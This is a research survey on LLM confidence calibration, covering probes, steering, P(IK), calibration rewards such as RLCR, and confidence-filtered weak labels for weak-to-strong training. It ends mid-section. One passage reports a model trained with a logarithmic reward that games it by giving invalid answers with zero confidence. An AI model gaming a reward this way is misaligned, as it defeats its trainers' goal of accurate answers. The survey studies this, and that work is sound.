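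Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested eight models, four of which reason before answering. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence, with no mention of abstention. It later saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or withhold it. Averaged over all the tests, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.16 higher for predicting this decision than for predicting whether the answer was correct. For token confidence, the difference was close to zero.

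That gap could appear even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, because if a model withheld every answer below a certain stated confidence, the score would predict its decisions perfectly. To test whether stated confidence also contains something unrelated to correctness, Kumaran removed the part that token confidence could predict. In the four models that don't reason first, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but was no better than chance at predicting correctness, at 0.49. This argument depends on token confidence being the better measure of correctness, which it was in those four models. In the reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons, so although the gap appeared there too, its cause is less clear.

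In the newer Gemma 4 31B, probes on the activations just after the answer predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later withhold that answer, although it had not yet seen any mention of withholding. The probes predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66, which in this test was no better than a combination of stated and token confidence.

This study also avoids the main weakness of the earlier steering experiment. Kumaran built a steering vector from trials with high and low stated confidence, recorded before the model had the option to withhold an answer, and removed the part it shared with a similar vector for token confidence. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence with the remaining part still made it withhold more answers. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, probably because the model withheld only about 15% of answers without steering. The part specific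 to token confidence also had an effect, so the decision seems to depend on both kinds of confidence.

### When the model forms its confidence

A model asked how sure it is of an answer might compute its confidence on request, or it might already have an estimate. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used the order of the text to distinguish these possibilities. Their prompt contained the answer, a line break, a request for a confidence rating, and a final colon, after which the model wrote its rating. The activations at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations at the line break could not depend on the request. If the model computed confidence only on request, there would be no confidence estimate at the line break to change.

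They ran several tests on Gemma 3 27B, mostly with trivia questions:

- **Steering.** Adding a confidence vector at the line break changed the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the final colon worked best later, at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break did nothing.
- **Restoring.** The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an uninformative average, and stated confidence fell to the lowest category. Putting back the original activations at the line break, at a single layer, recovered about 24% of the lost confidence. Doing the same one token later recovered none.
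- **Swapping.** They copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Copying from another high-confidence question had much less effect, so the activations carried confidence and not just the content of the other answer.
- **Blocking.** They prevented the final colon from drawing on the question and answer directly. This changed about 10% of the ratings, the same as blocking an irrelevant token. Blocking the line break instead changed about 21%.

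These tests suggest that the model evaluates an answer by the time the answer is complete, stores the result just after it and retrieves that result when asked. The result is stored in more than one place. With a longer prompt, blocking the direct path from the line break to the colon had no effect, probably because the information also travelled through the tokens in between. The prompt also began by telling the model that it would see an answer it had given earlier, which could have led it to evaluate the answer.

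The stored estimate contains information beyond the answer's token probabilities. Six measures of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Most of the main results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B and for Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. But in Magistral, overwriting the activations at the line break did not disrupt the rating, apparently because the model's written reasoning contained the same information.

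This stored signal also predicts whether a model will reject its own answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B saw its own trivia answers again and judged whether each was correct. It accepted 98% of the right answers but also 68% of the wrong ones. A probe at the line break predicted which wrong answers Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.892) better than its stated confidence did (0.737). When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the activations weakly predicted whether the new answer would be right (AUROC 0.614), but its stated confidence and token probabilities did not.

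The probe predicted Gemma's verdict well (0.892), but that verdict was wrong for 68% of the errors. The 68% matters more to a team that checks labels, because even a probe that predicted the verdict perfectly would miss those errors.

### Separate directions for confidence and accuracy

If a model's stated confidence mostly follows something other than correctness, the model might represent confidence and correctness separately. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) tested this on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times and fitted a probe to predict the share of correct answers. In a separate prompt, they asked the model to rate its confidence that it could answer the question correctly, without answering it, and fitted a second probe to predict the rating.

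On new questions, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The directions they used were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical). Removing the ten directions that best predicted accuracy left the confidence probe with at least 96% of its explanatory power. The model therefore has information about its accuracy that its stated confidence largely doesn't reflect.

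The cosine between the two directions also depends on the prompt. When Miao and Ungar recomputed the directions as differences between average activations, the cosine reached 0.26 with a prompt that asked the model only to rate its confidence. It fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked for a rating and then a solution in the same reply. They call this effect "reasoning contamination" and recommend asking for confidence in a separate call. The name may be misleading, because they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

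The researchers then used steering to make stated confidence match the accuracy probe's prediction. Suppose a model would normally state 90% confidence on a problem, but the probe predicts that it solves such problems 40% of the time. The researchers had already measured how much steering produces each average level of stated confidence, so they would apply the amount that gives 40%. This greatly reduced calibration error on a set of mathematics problems.

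| Model | ECE, unsteered | ECE, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The steering is useful if a person will read the model's written confidence. Someone selecting labels doesn't need it, because the probe has already produced a confidence score.

Steering can also improve calibration without improving the ranking of answers. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of two 3-billion-parameter models that raise stated confidence. They used cases where a model was confident in a wrong answer but much less confident when that answer was replaced with the true one. They traced most of the effect to a small set of components, mainly in the middle and later layers, and adjusted the ten most important ones in the same way for every question.

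On PopQA, a set of factual questions, this adjustment reduced Llama-3.2-3B's ECE from 0.570 to as little as 0.018. At that setting the Brier score was 0.161, while a milder adjustment had a higher ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score of 0.146. The model's answers were the same at both settings, so the one with the lower ECE must have separated right answers from wrong ones less well. The milder adjustment would therefore be better for choosing which labels to keep or check.

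### Which signal to use for selecting labels

A model's stated confidence reflects only part of what it represents internally, so a probe may recover information that the stated number leaves out. How useful that information is depends on what the probe is trained to predict. A probe trained to predict the model's stated confidence, or whether the model will stand by an answer, can do so very accurately and still give high scores to wrong answers that the model is confident in. A team deciding which answers to label therefore needs a probe trained to predict whether answers are correct.

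Even then, the gain may be small. For Gemma 4, a correctness probe did no better than stated and token confidence combined, which is easier to try first. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe looks more promising, but like other probes given only the question, it may partly be detecting the question's difficulty.

The evidence also covers only a few models. The experiments that steered abstention used two Gemma models, and those that corrected stated confidence used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Most of the questions were short and factual, and many were multiple choice. A model that labels contracts or checks proofs may reason for thousands of tokens before answering, and its uncertainty could be spread across all of them. Magistral already shows some of this spread on trivia, which suggests that a probe at a single position could miss more on longer tasks.

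## Experiments that train a model to predict its own accuracy

Researchers have also fine-tuned a model on records of which questions it answered correctly, so that it produces a better confidence score directly. Fitting a probe leaves the model unchanged, but fine-tuning requires a training run and can change the model's answers as well as its confidence.

### The probability that I know

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering a question, the probability that they would get it right. They called this P(IK), for "probability that I know". To make the training labels, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times and graded each answer. If 20 of the 30 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", so the best prediction for that question was two-thirds. They added an output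 that produces one number at the end of the question and fine-tuned it together with the whole model.

These labels record how often the model succeeds, which can differ from what it knows. For example, a model that picks a random number from 1 to 100 when asked to name a composite number in that range will be right about three-quarters of the time.

The table shows the AUROC of P(IK) for a model with 52 billion parameters, trained either on trivia alone or on the first four tasks listed. Neither training set included the word problems.

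| Test task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Guessing a passage's last word | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia carried over well to arithmetic but poorly to the other three tasks. Calibration also worsened. The model trained on trivia gave low scores to nearly every last-word question. On GSM8K, the wider training mostly replaced underconfidence with overconfidence.

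P(IK) responded sensibly to information in the prompt, although the training had included no such examples. The model gave a score of 18% to a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised the score to 78%. Hints for word problems also raised the score. Even hints that led to a wrong answer raised it somewhat, though less than good hints did.

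To test whether P(IK) measures more than a question's difficulty, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data. On questions that only one model could answer, each model's average score was higher for the questions it could answer itself (46% against 41% for one model, 48% against 41% for the other). So some of the score is specific to the model, but most of it seems to reflect what makes a question hard for both. Ashuach and colleagues later found similar results with probes.

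### A reward for honest confidence

P(IK) comes from an added output, so it doesn't appear in the model's text. Another approach is to have the model state its confidence along with its answer, and to give it a reward that depends on both. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. The usual reward for training reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. RLCR subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence *q*:

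$$R=z-(q-z)^2$$

where *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer given with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one given with full confidence earns −1.

Suppose the answer has a probability *p* of being right. The expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when *q* = *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model gets the highest reward, *p*², by stating its true accuracy. At *p* = 0.8, the reward is 0.64 if the model states 0.8 and 0.60 if it states 1. Under the usual reward, it would be 0.8 in both cases. A small exaggeration lowers the reward only slightly, by 0.01 if the model states 0.9.

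Because *p*² grows with *p*, the model also gets a higher expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. Some other ways of scoring confidence lack this property. If the logarithmic score replaces the squared error, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 has a reward of 0. By the same calculation, the deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

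Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a guessing game with five options. The model trained with the logarithmic score learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so it was perfectly calibrated, with an accuracy of zero. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version did not collapse and did only slightly worse than RLCR, but a model rewarded only for calibration did collapse.

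### Results of training with the reward

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence as a number. "New tasks" in the table are six other sets of questions on trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

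| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, new tasks | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Usual reward, token confidence | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Usual reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

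RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. AUROC matters more for choosing which labels to check, and on HotpotQA it was slightly higher for the token confidence of the model trained with the usual reward. RLCR ranked answers better on the new tasks, though its advantage varied between models. With OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, RLCR's AUROC was only 0.58 on HotpotQA, but 0.65 and 0.71 on the new tasks.

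The RLCR model did poorly on some new tasks, which the averages don't show. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, it was right 12% of the time with a calibration error of 0.34, which implies an average confidence of around 46%.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA and wrote fewer than half as many tokens. Asking the model trained with the usual reward for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

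The experiment is also evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning makes calibration worse, but the effect is smaller than people often suggest. On HotpotQA, the usual reward lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose. On the new tasks, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In both cases the final ECE equals the model's error rate, as it would if the model reported 100% confidence every time. The AUROC of 0.50 is also consistent with this. Average confidence before training must have been around 93%, so it carried little information for training to remove.

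Among other models, ECE on new tasks stayed at 0.48 for OLMo-2 and rose from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues used a different training set and found that ECE rose from 0.469 to 0.515 for Qwen3-8B. Damani and colleagues also used different prompts to get the confidence of the untrained and trained models, which could account for some of the difference in their results.

### Two ways to improve on the reward

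Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model actually writes. If it writes 95% or 100% nearly every time, it will almost never try 30% on a hard question and find that this earns more. Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards or away from each value shrinks in proportion to how often the model writes it. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise, because the model moved between a few high values without separating right answers from wrong ones. (On their mathematics test sets, RLCR still had a higher AUROC than the original model, 0.824 compared with 0.719.)

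Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer is scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The target confidence for an answer is the average of its score and the share of right answers to that question. If 40% of the answers are right, the target is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7 for a right answer and (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2 for a wrong one. The average target is still 0.4, but because right and wrong answers to the same question have different targets, the model can't predict them from the question's difficulty alone. The researchers use equal numbers of examples for each target value, and train the model to imitate the reasoning only of right answers.

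Starting RLCR from this model reduced ECE on the mathematics tests from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863. On general questions, ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182 and AUROC rose from 0.694 to 0.713. Four other reinforcement learning methods also improved. CalibSFT alone was less useful for ranking, since it lowered AUROC on general questions from 0.657 to 0.612 while nearly halving ECE.

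*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of unwritten values without reinforcement learning. When a model is about to write its confidence, it assigns a probability to every number from 0 to 100. ConfTuner computes the squared error that each number would produce and averages these errors, weighted by the model's probabilities. For a wrong answer, training to reduce this average shifts probability towards the number 0, even if the model would have written 99. Training needed only 2,000 marked HotpotQA answers, one per question, and took four minutes on four GPUs.

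Across five datasets, four of them new, ConfTuner raised mean AUROC from 0.592 to 0.674 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.616 to 0.686 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.522 to 0.681 for Ministral-8B. Li and colleagues also sent the 100 to 400 Llama answers with the lowest confidence scores to GPT-4o for revision. On HotpotQA, final accuracy was up to 9.3% higher when they selected the answers using ConfTuner's scores rather than the original model's.

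One of the new datasets, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that commonly mislead people, so models should make many confident errors on it. AUROC on TruthfulQA rose to about 0.69 for Qwen and Ministral but only from 0.543 to 0.574 for Llama, which was Llama's smallest gain on any of the five datasets.

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

A higher AUROC doesn't reveal what a model has learned to detect. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated this with ten small open models and multiple-choice questions. With a fixed list of options, they could calculate two quantities exactly from the model's probabilities. One is accuracy, the probability that the model gives to the right option. The other is consistency, which measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

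$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Here *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the *M* options, using natural logarithms. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it gives one option all the probability. It is close to what sample agreement would estimate from many repeated answers. The table below gives three examples with four options.

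| The model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each other | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each other | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 40% on the right option; 30%, 20% and 10% on the others | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The researchers fine-tuned each model, together with a probe on its final activations, to predict its accuracy on a question before answering. They did this separately for general academic questions, medical questions and simple arithmetic. The academic and arithmetic questions had either four or ten options. They divided each dataset by topic, so a model trained on surgery and pharmacology, for instance, was tested on ophthalmology and physiology.

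Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy on the held-out topics. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it improved for every model on every dataset. Some of that increase may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of a written percentage, but there was no untrained probe to show how much.

On the medical questions, however, the trained score followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B, its correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The difference came mostly from questions on which the model reliably chose the same wrong option. The model's accuracy on these questions was close to zero, but many of them got high scores. The model also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its actual accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

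The pattern was the same for general academic questions but reversed for arithmetic, where Qwen3.5-9B's score had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The held-out arithmetic topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training set included harder multiplication as well as addition and subtraction with one-digit numbers, so the test questions were very similar to the training questions. When the researchers applied the scores trained on arithmetic to medical and academic questions, the scores again followed consistency.

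Distance from the training data therefore seems to matter more than the subject. For each of 38,581 test questions, Yax and colleagues measured the average distance to the 100 most similar training questions. As the distance increased, the score tended to be closer to consistency and further from accuracy (correlation 0.49).

The order in which the models learned supports the same conclusion. Early in training, the score followed consistency on all the datasets. With more training on medical and academic questions, it came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the held-out topics. The models had apparently learned how well they did on particular questions, which didn't help with new ones.

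The probe might only be reading the answer probabilities, because it sits next to the layer that produces them. To test this, the researchers retrained everything with a probe halfway through the network. The scores were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.55 instead of 0.73, but they still followed consistency on academic and medical questions. The advantage for accuracy on arithmetic mostly disappeared.

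### Why this matters for allocating supervision

Suppose a company pays experts to mark a model's answers about employment contracts, trains a confidence score on those marks, and then uses the score to rank the model's answers to tax questions. If the score on tax questions reflects how consistently the model gives the same answer, the lowest-ranked answers will be ones where the model was close to guessing. But where the model has firmly learned a wrong tax rule, its answers will rank near the top. Neither checking the lowest-ranked answers nor training a student model on the highest-ranked ones will catch these errors.

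The company has paid for correctness labels, but on the new topic it does roughly as well as it would have with sample agreement, which needs no labels. It still avoids having to generate several answers to each question, which may be worthwhile. It shouldn't assume that training on correctness has taught the model to recognise its confident errors.

The practical remedy is to take correctness labels from the pool that the score will be used on, drawn at random so that they include confident answers. Even this may not be enough, because the arithmetic experiment trained on 108,000 questions from one simple template, far more than any expert would mark. Yax and colleagues also held out whole topics, so they didn't directly measure how well the score works on new medical questions from a topic it trained on. The distance result suggests that it would work better on those questions than on a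 new topic, but we don't know how much better.

They argue that such errors may be undetectable from inside the model, since a model can be as confident in a false answer as in a true one. This is plausible for misconceptions learned from training data, but probably too pessimistic as a general rule. Kirin's probe could partly separate right answers from wrong ones even when every sample agreed. That probe was trained on similar logic questions, so the two results are compatible.

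The study covers small models that answered without reasoning. A larger model that works through a problem before rating its answer has more information on which to base that rating, and nobody has yet repeated the analysis on such a model.

### How many correctness labels are needed

If a model learns about its own consistency before its accuracy, it makes sense to teach consistency with labels that require no expert time. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a two-stage method called EliCal. In the first stage, the model answers about 560,000 factual questions 20 times each and learns to predict the share of these answers that agree with its main answer. In the second stage, it trains on only 1,000 questions with known answers to learn to predict its accuracy.

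The table gives the mean AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B, on held-out questions from the five training datasets and on five other datasets.

| Method | Training datasets | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Sample agreement, 20 samples | 0.736 | 0.702 |
| First stage only | 0.712 | 0.697 |
| 1,000 correctness labels only | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| Both stages, 1,000 correctness labels | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| 560,000 correctness labels only | 0.862 | 0.858 |

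With both stages, 1,000 labels did nearly as well as 560,000. The first stage alone almost matched sample agreement, and it needs no repeated answers after training. Generating 20 answers to each of 560,000 questions takes a lot of compute, but using two per question in the first stage worked equally well, with a final AUROC of 0.844. For a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, training on 1,000 labels alone gave an AUROC of 0.793 on the training datasets, so the first stage added less.

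Each "label" here is a question with a known answer. Another model compared the known answer with all 20 answers sampled for that question. An expert would therefore have to write 1,000 correct answers, which is more work than marking 1,000 answers right or wrong, but far less than marking 20,000.

The results on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, are relevant to confident errors. Sample agreement was barely informative on this dataset, with an AUROC of 0.554. The first stage inherited this weakness, with an AUROC of 0.544, but the second stage raised it to 0.821, even though only some of the 1,000 labels came from these questions. So a few correctness labels from a pool that includes similar questions can improve a confidence score where agreement fails. The model may have learned which types of question it tends to get wrong, without being able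 to tell a right answer from a wrong one within a type. That would still help an expert decide which answers to check.

The good results on other datasets may not contradict the finding that only consistency transfers, because most of these datasets also consist of short factual questions based on Wikipedia and were probably close to the training data. On multiple-choice exam questions, which are quite different, EliCal did better than training on correctness labels alone, even when both used all 560,000 labels. This would be expected if what the model learns from agreement transfers more widely than what it learns from correctness labels.

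### A planned experiment that failed

Cacioli tried to teach a small model to write a useful confidence score, and preregistered the method and success criteria. Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The target confidence for each question ranged from 5% if none of the ten answers were right to 95% if all were. Because these targets come from an answer key, the experiment doesn't test whether a model can learn from agreement among its answers alone.

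The project trained the model only on the 1,107 questions where its most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. Nearly all of these questions had a target of 95%, and the model learned to write 95% for every question. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, so the project stopped, as its registered rules required.

Afterwards, Cacioli added the other 893 questions and trained again, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets, shuffled among the questions, stayed at 0.501, so the improvement didn't come from practice with the format. The second attempt was unplanned and needs replication, but the first fairly clearly failed because its training examples never expressed doubt, so the model couldn't learn when to express it. A team that keeps only correct answers for confidence training would have the same problem.

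Even the successful version wrote only two confidence values, 5% for 494 answers and 95% for 498, and its accuracy still fell, to 49.7%. Of the answers given 95% confidence, 22.9% were wrong. An expert who checked only the 494 low-confidence answers would find about 384 errors and miss about 114.

A simple probe on the original model's activations reached an AUROC of 0.805 on the same test questions, and 0.837 at the best layer, without changing any of the model's answers. The probe is the better choice for someone who can access the activations and only needs to select labels. Training the model to write its confidence is more useful when other people or programs will see only its text.

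## Training students on the labels a teacher is surest of

A confidence score that ranks labels well doesn't guarantee a better student, because the student also needs enough examples, and those examples need to resemble the questions it will later answer. Several research groups have tested this with similar experiments. A weak teacher labels a pool of questions, and the researchers rank the labels by a confidence score. They train a student on the top-ranked labels, or on all the labels with more weight on the higher-ranked ones. For comparison, they train copies of the student on randomly chosen weak labels and on true labels, then give all of them the same test.

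The comparison with random weak labels shows what the score contributes if the training sets are the same size. The comparison with true labels shows how much improvement is still possible.

### Filtering and weighting by agreement

Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, measured agreement by asking the teacher several versions of each question. They reordered the options in multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o reword mathematics problems. Their filter kept the half of the questions for which the teacher's answers had the lowest entropy.

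Their weighting method kept every question. It multiplied the training loss for each answer *a* by

$$S(a)=\frac{e^{p(a)/T}}{\sum_k e^{p(k)/T}}$$

where *p* is the share of the teacher's answers that match, the sum covers the distinct answers, and *T* is 0.2. Suppose the teacher answers a question five times with 10%, 10%, 5%, 5% and 2%. The answers 10% and 5% each get a weight of 0.42, and 2% gets 0.16. If all five answers agree, each has a weight of 1, and if all five differ, each has 0.2. A question that confuses the teacher therefore still counts, but for less. A wrong answer that the teacher gives all five times counts in full.

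Guo and Yang tested four pairs of models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on four datasets. The table shows the student's accuracy for one pair, Llama 2 7B teaching Llama 3 8B, with weak-label training sets of equal size.

| Dataset | Teacher | Unselected weak labels | Filtered | Weighted | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 80.1% | 78.6% | 84.1% | 82.2% | 89.1% |
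| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 40.4% | 44.8% | 47.1% | 51.0% | 60.9% |
| ETHICS (moral judgements) | 79.0% | 60.5% | 80.4% | 70.6% | 86.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.8% | 7.1% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 12.6% |

Filtering did at least as well as using unselected labels in 15 of the 16 combinations of models and dataset, and weighting did better in 13. The largest gains were on ETHICS, where the student trained on unselected labels had done far worse than its teacher. The GSM8K results mean little, because the prompt required the answer before any reasoning and even training on true labels produced a very weak student.

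For all four pairs, filtering beat weighting on HellaSwag and ETHICS but lost to it on MMLU. The teachers were right on 79% to 89% of the first two datasets but on only 40% to 58% of MMLU. Discarding half the questions may do more harm when a dataset covers many subjects and the teacher is unsure about most of them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of noisy rewards, describes a later case with a similar result. An automatic checker's approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time. Using its verdicts as weights in a vote still helped, but discarding the answers it rejected did harm.

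Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, took their confidence from several teachers. Five models with about a billion parameters each judged whether proposed answers to science questions were correct, and were right 69% to 73% of the time. The simple way to combine them is to average the student's loss over the five labels. In the Bayesian version, the student instead outputs a positive number *α* for each class. A class's share of the total is its probability, and the total *α*₀ measures how much evidence the student claims to have. For example, (8, 2) and (4, 1) both mean 80%, but (8, 2) claims twice the evidence. The loss for a label *k* is

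$$\log\alpha_0-\log\alpha_k+\text{penalty}$$

The first two terms depend only on the probability, so they are the same for (8, 2) and (4, 1). The penalty grows with the evidence for classes other than the labeled one. When teachers disagree, the student therefore does best by outputting little evidence.

With five teachers, the Bayesian student scored 86.6% (a PGR of 0.83), compared with 85.3% for averaging (0.75) and 89.8% for training on true labels. The Bayesian method did better only when the loss included a term that reinforced the student's own predictions. Without that term, both methods scored about 83%. On a second task, extracting details such as restaurant names from spoken requests, the Bayesian method's PGR was 0.67 and the best result from averaging was 0.61. The standard deviation between runs on that task was about 0.17, so the difference is hard to interpret.

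### How strict the filter should be

In mathematics, agreement among a model's sampled answers is a reasonable basis for filtering labels. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled a 3-billion-parameter model 64 times on each of 500 problems. Answers that came up often were mostly right, rare ones were mostly wrong, and those in between were mixed.

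*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how the student's accuracy changes as the filter gets stricter. Llama 3 8B taught Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek 7B taught DeepSeek 67B. The teacher solved each problem ten times with written reasoning, and its most common answer became the label if enough of the solutions gave it. The table shows the student's accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

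| Labels used | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Teacher's own accuracy) | 74.8% | 23.8% | 48.4% | 11.4% |
| Unfiltered | 75.2% | 27.2% | 62.4% | 16.8% |
| At least 30% agreement | 79.4% | 27.2% | 68.7% | 21.2% |
| At least 50% | 79.0% | 30.0% | 69.7% | 17.6% |
| At least 70% | 80.3% | 34.4% | 71.1% | 16.4% |
| At least 90% | 80.1% | 32.6% | 68.4% | 12.0% |
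| 100% | 78.2% | 22.6% | 67.6% | not reported |
| True labels | 80.4% | 33.2% | 75.7% | 19.6% |

For Llama 3 on GSM8K, the 70% threshold raised PGR from 7% to 99%, but accuracy rose by only 5.1 points because the teacher and the ceiling were 5.6 points apart. The 30% threshold already produced most of the gain. Part of the gain may come from voting rather than filtering, since the unfiltered student appears to have learned from a single answer per question instead of the most common of ten.

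Requiring all ten solutions to agree lowered accuracy in every case with a result. On MATH it left the Llama student worse than its own teacher, although these were the most accurate labels available. Shi and colleagues found that the strictest filters changed the mix of questions. The mean difficulty of the remaining MATH problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share about counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. The student therefore got little practice on the kind of problem that makes up much of the test. Stricter filters also leave fewer problems, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of having fewer problems from the effect of having easier ones.

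The best threshold was 70% for Llama 3 on MATH but 30% for DeepSeek. The DeepSeek teacher solved only 11% of the problems, and its answers probably agreed with each other mainly on the easiest ones. With DeepSeek, every threshold from 60% up, including the 70% that worked best for Llama 3, produced a student that did worse on MATH than one trained with no filter.

Shi and colleagues compared the thresholds on the test questions, which somewhat overstates how well the best ones perform. With DeepSeek on MATH, the 30% threshold had a PGR of 120% on the usual 500 test problems and 99% on a larger set of about 5,000. The comparison requires true labels, though a few hundred checked answers would be enough for a rough version.

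### Relabelling the discarded questions

The trained student is better than its teacher, so it can try the questions that the filter removed. In the second stage, Shi and colleagues had it answer each discarded question repeatedly and kept the answers with high agreement across attempts. They added these to the first training set and trained a fresh copy of the original strong model on the combined set. The table shows the results for Llama 3 on GSM8K, using the best second-stage filter in each row.

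| First-stage threshold | After first stage | Second stage, filtered | Second stage, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.0% | 80.9% | 78.3% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 81.5% | 78.8% |
| 70% | 80.3% | 81.2% | 80.3% |
| 80% | 80.1% | 80.7% | 79.6% |

The new labels helped only after filtering. Adding all of them usually did slight harm, even though a better model had produced them.

The second stage was much less reliable on harder problems. It helped Llama 3 on GSM8K with all 16 combinations of thresholds that Shi and colleagues tried, but on MATH it helped with only 4 of 15. Llama 3's best MATH result rose from 34.4% to 35.2%, a gain of four problems out of 500. DeepSeek's best results rose from 71.1% to 72.9% on GSM8K and from 21.2% to 21.8% on MATH, and a third round added a little more to each.

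Gains were also small on a science task with fixed answers, where the filter used the teacher's answer probabilities. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 88.6% without filtering, 89.4% after the first stage, and 89.7% after the second. The ceiling was 93.5%.

Relabelling recovers questions on which the teacher was unsure. It does not correct confident errors, because a question to which the teacher gives the same wrong answer all ten times goes into the first training set and is never relabelled.

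### Selecting labels with a probe

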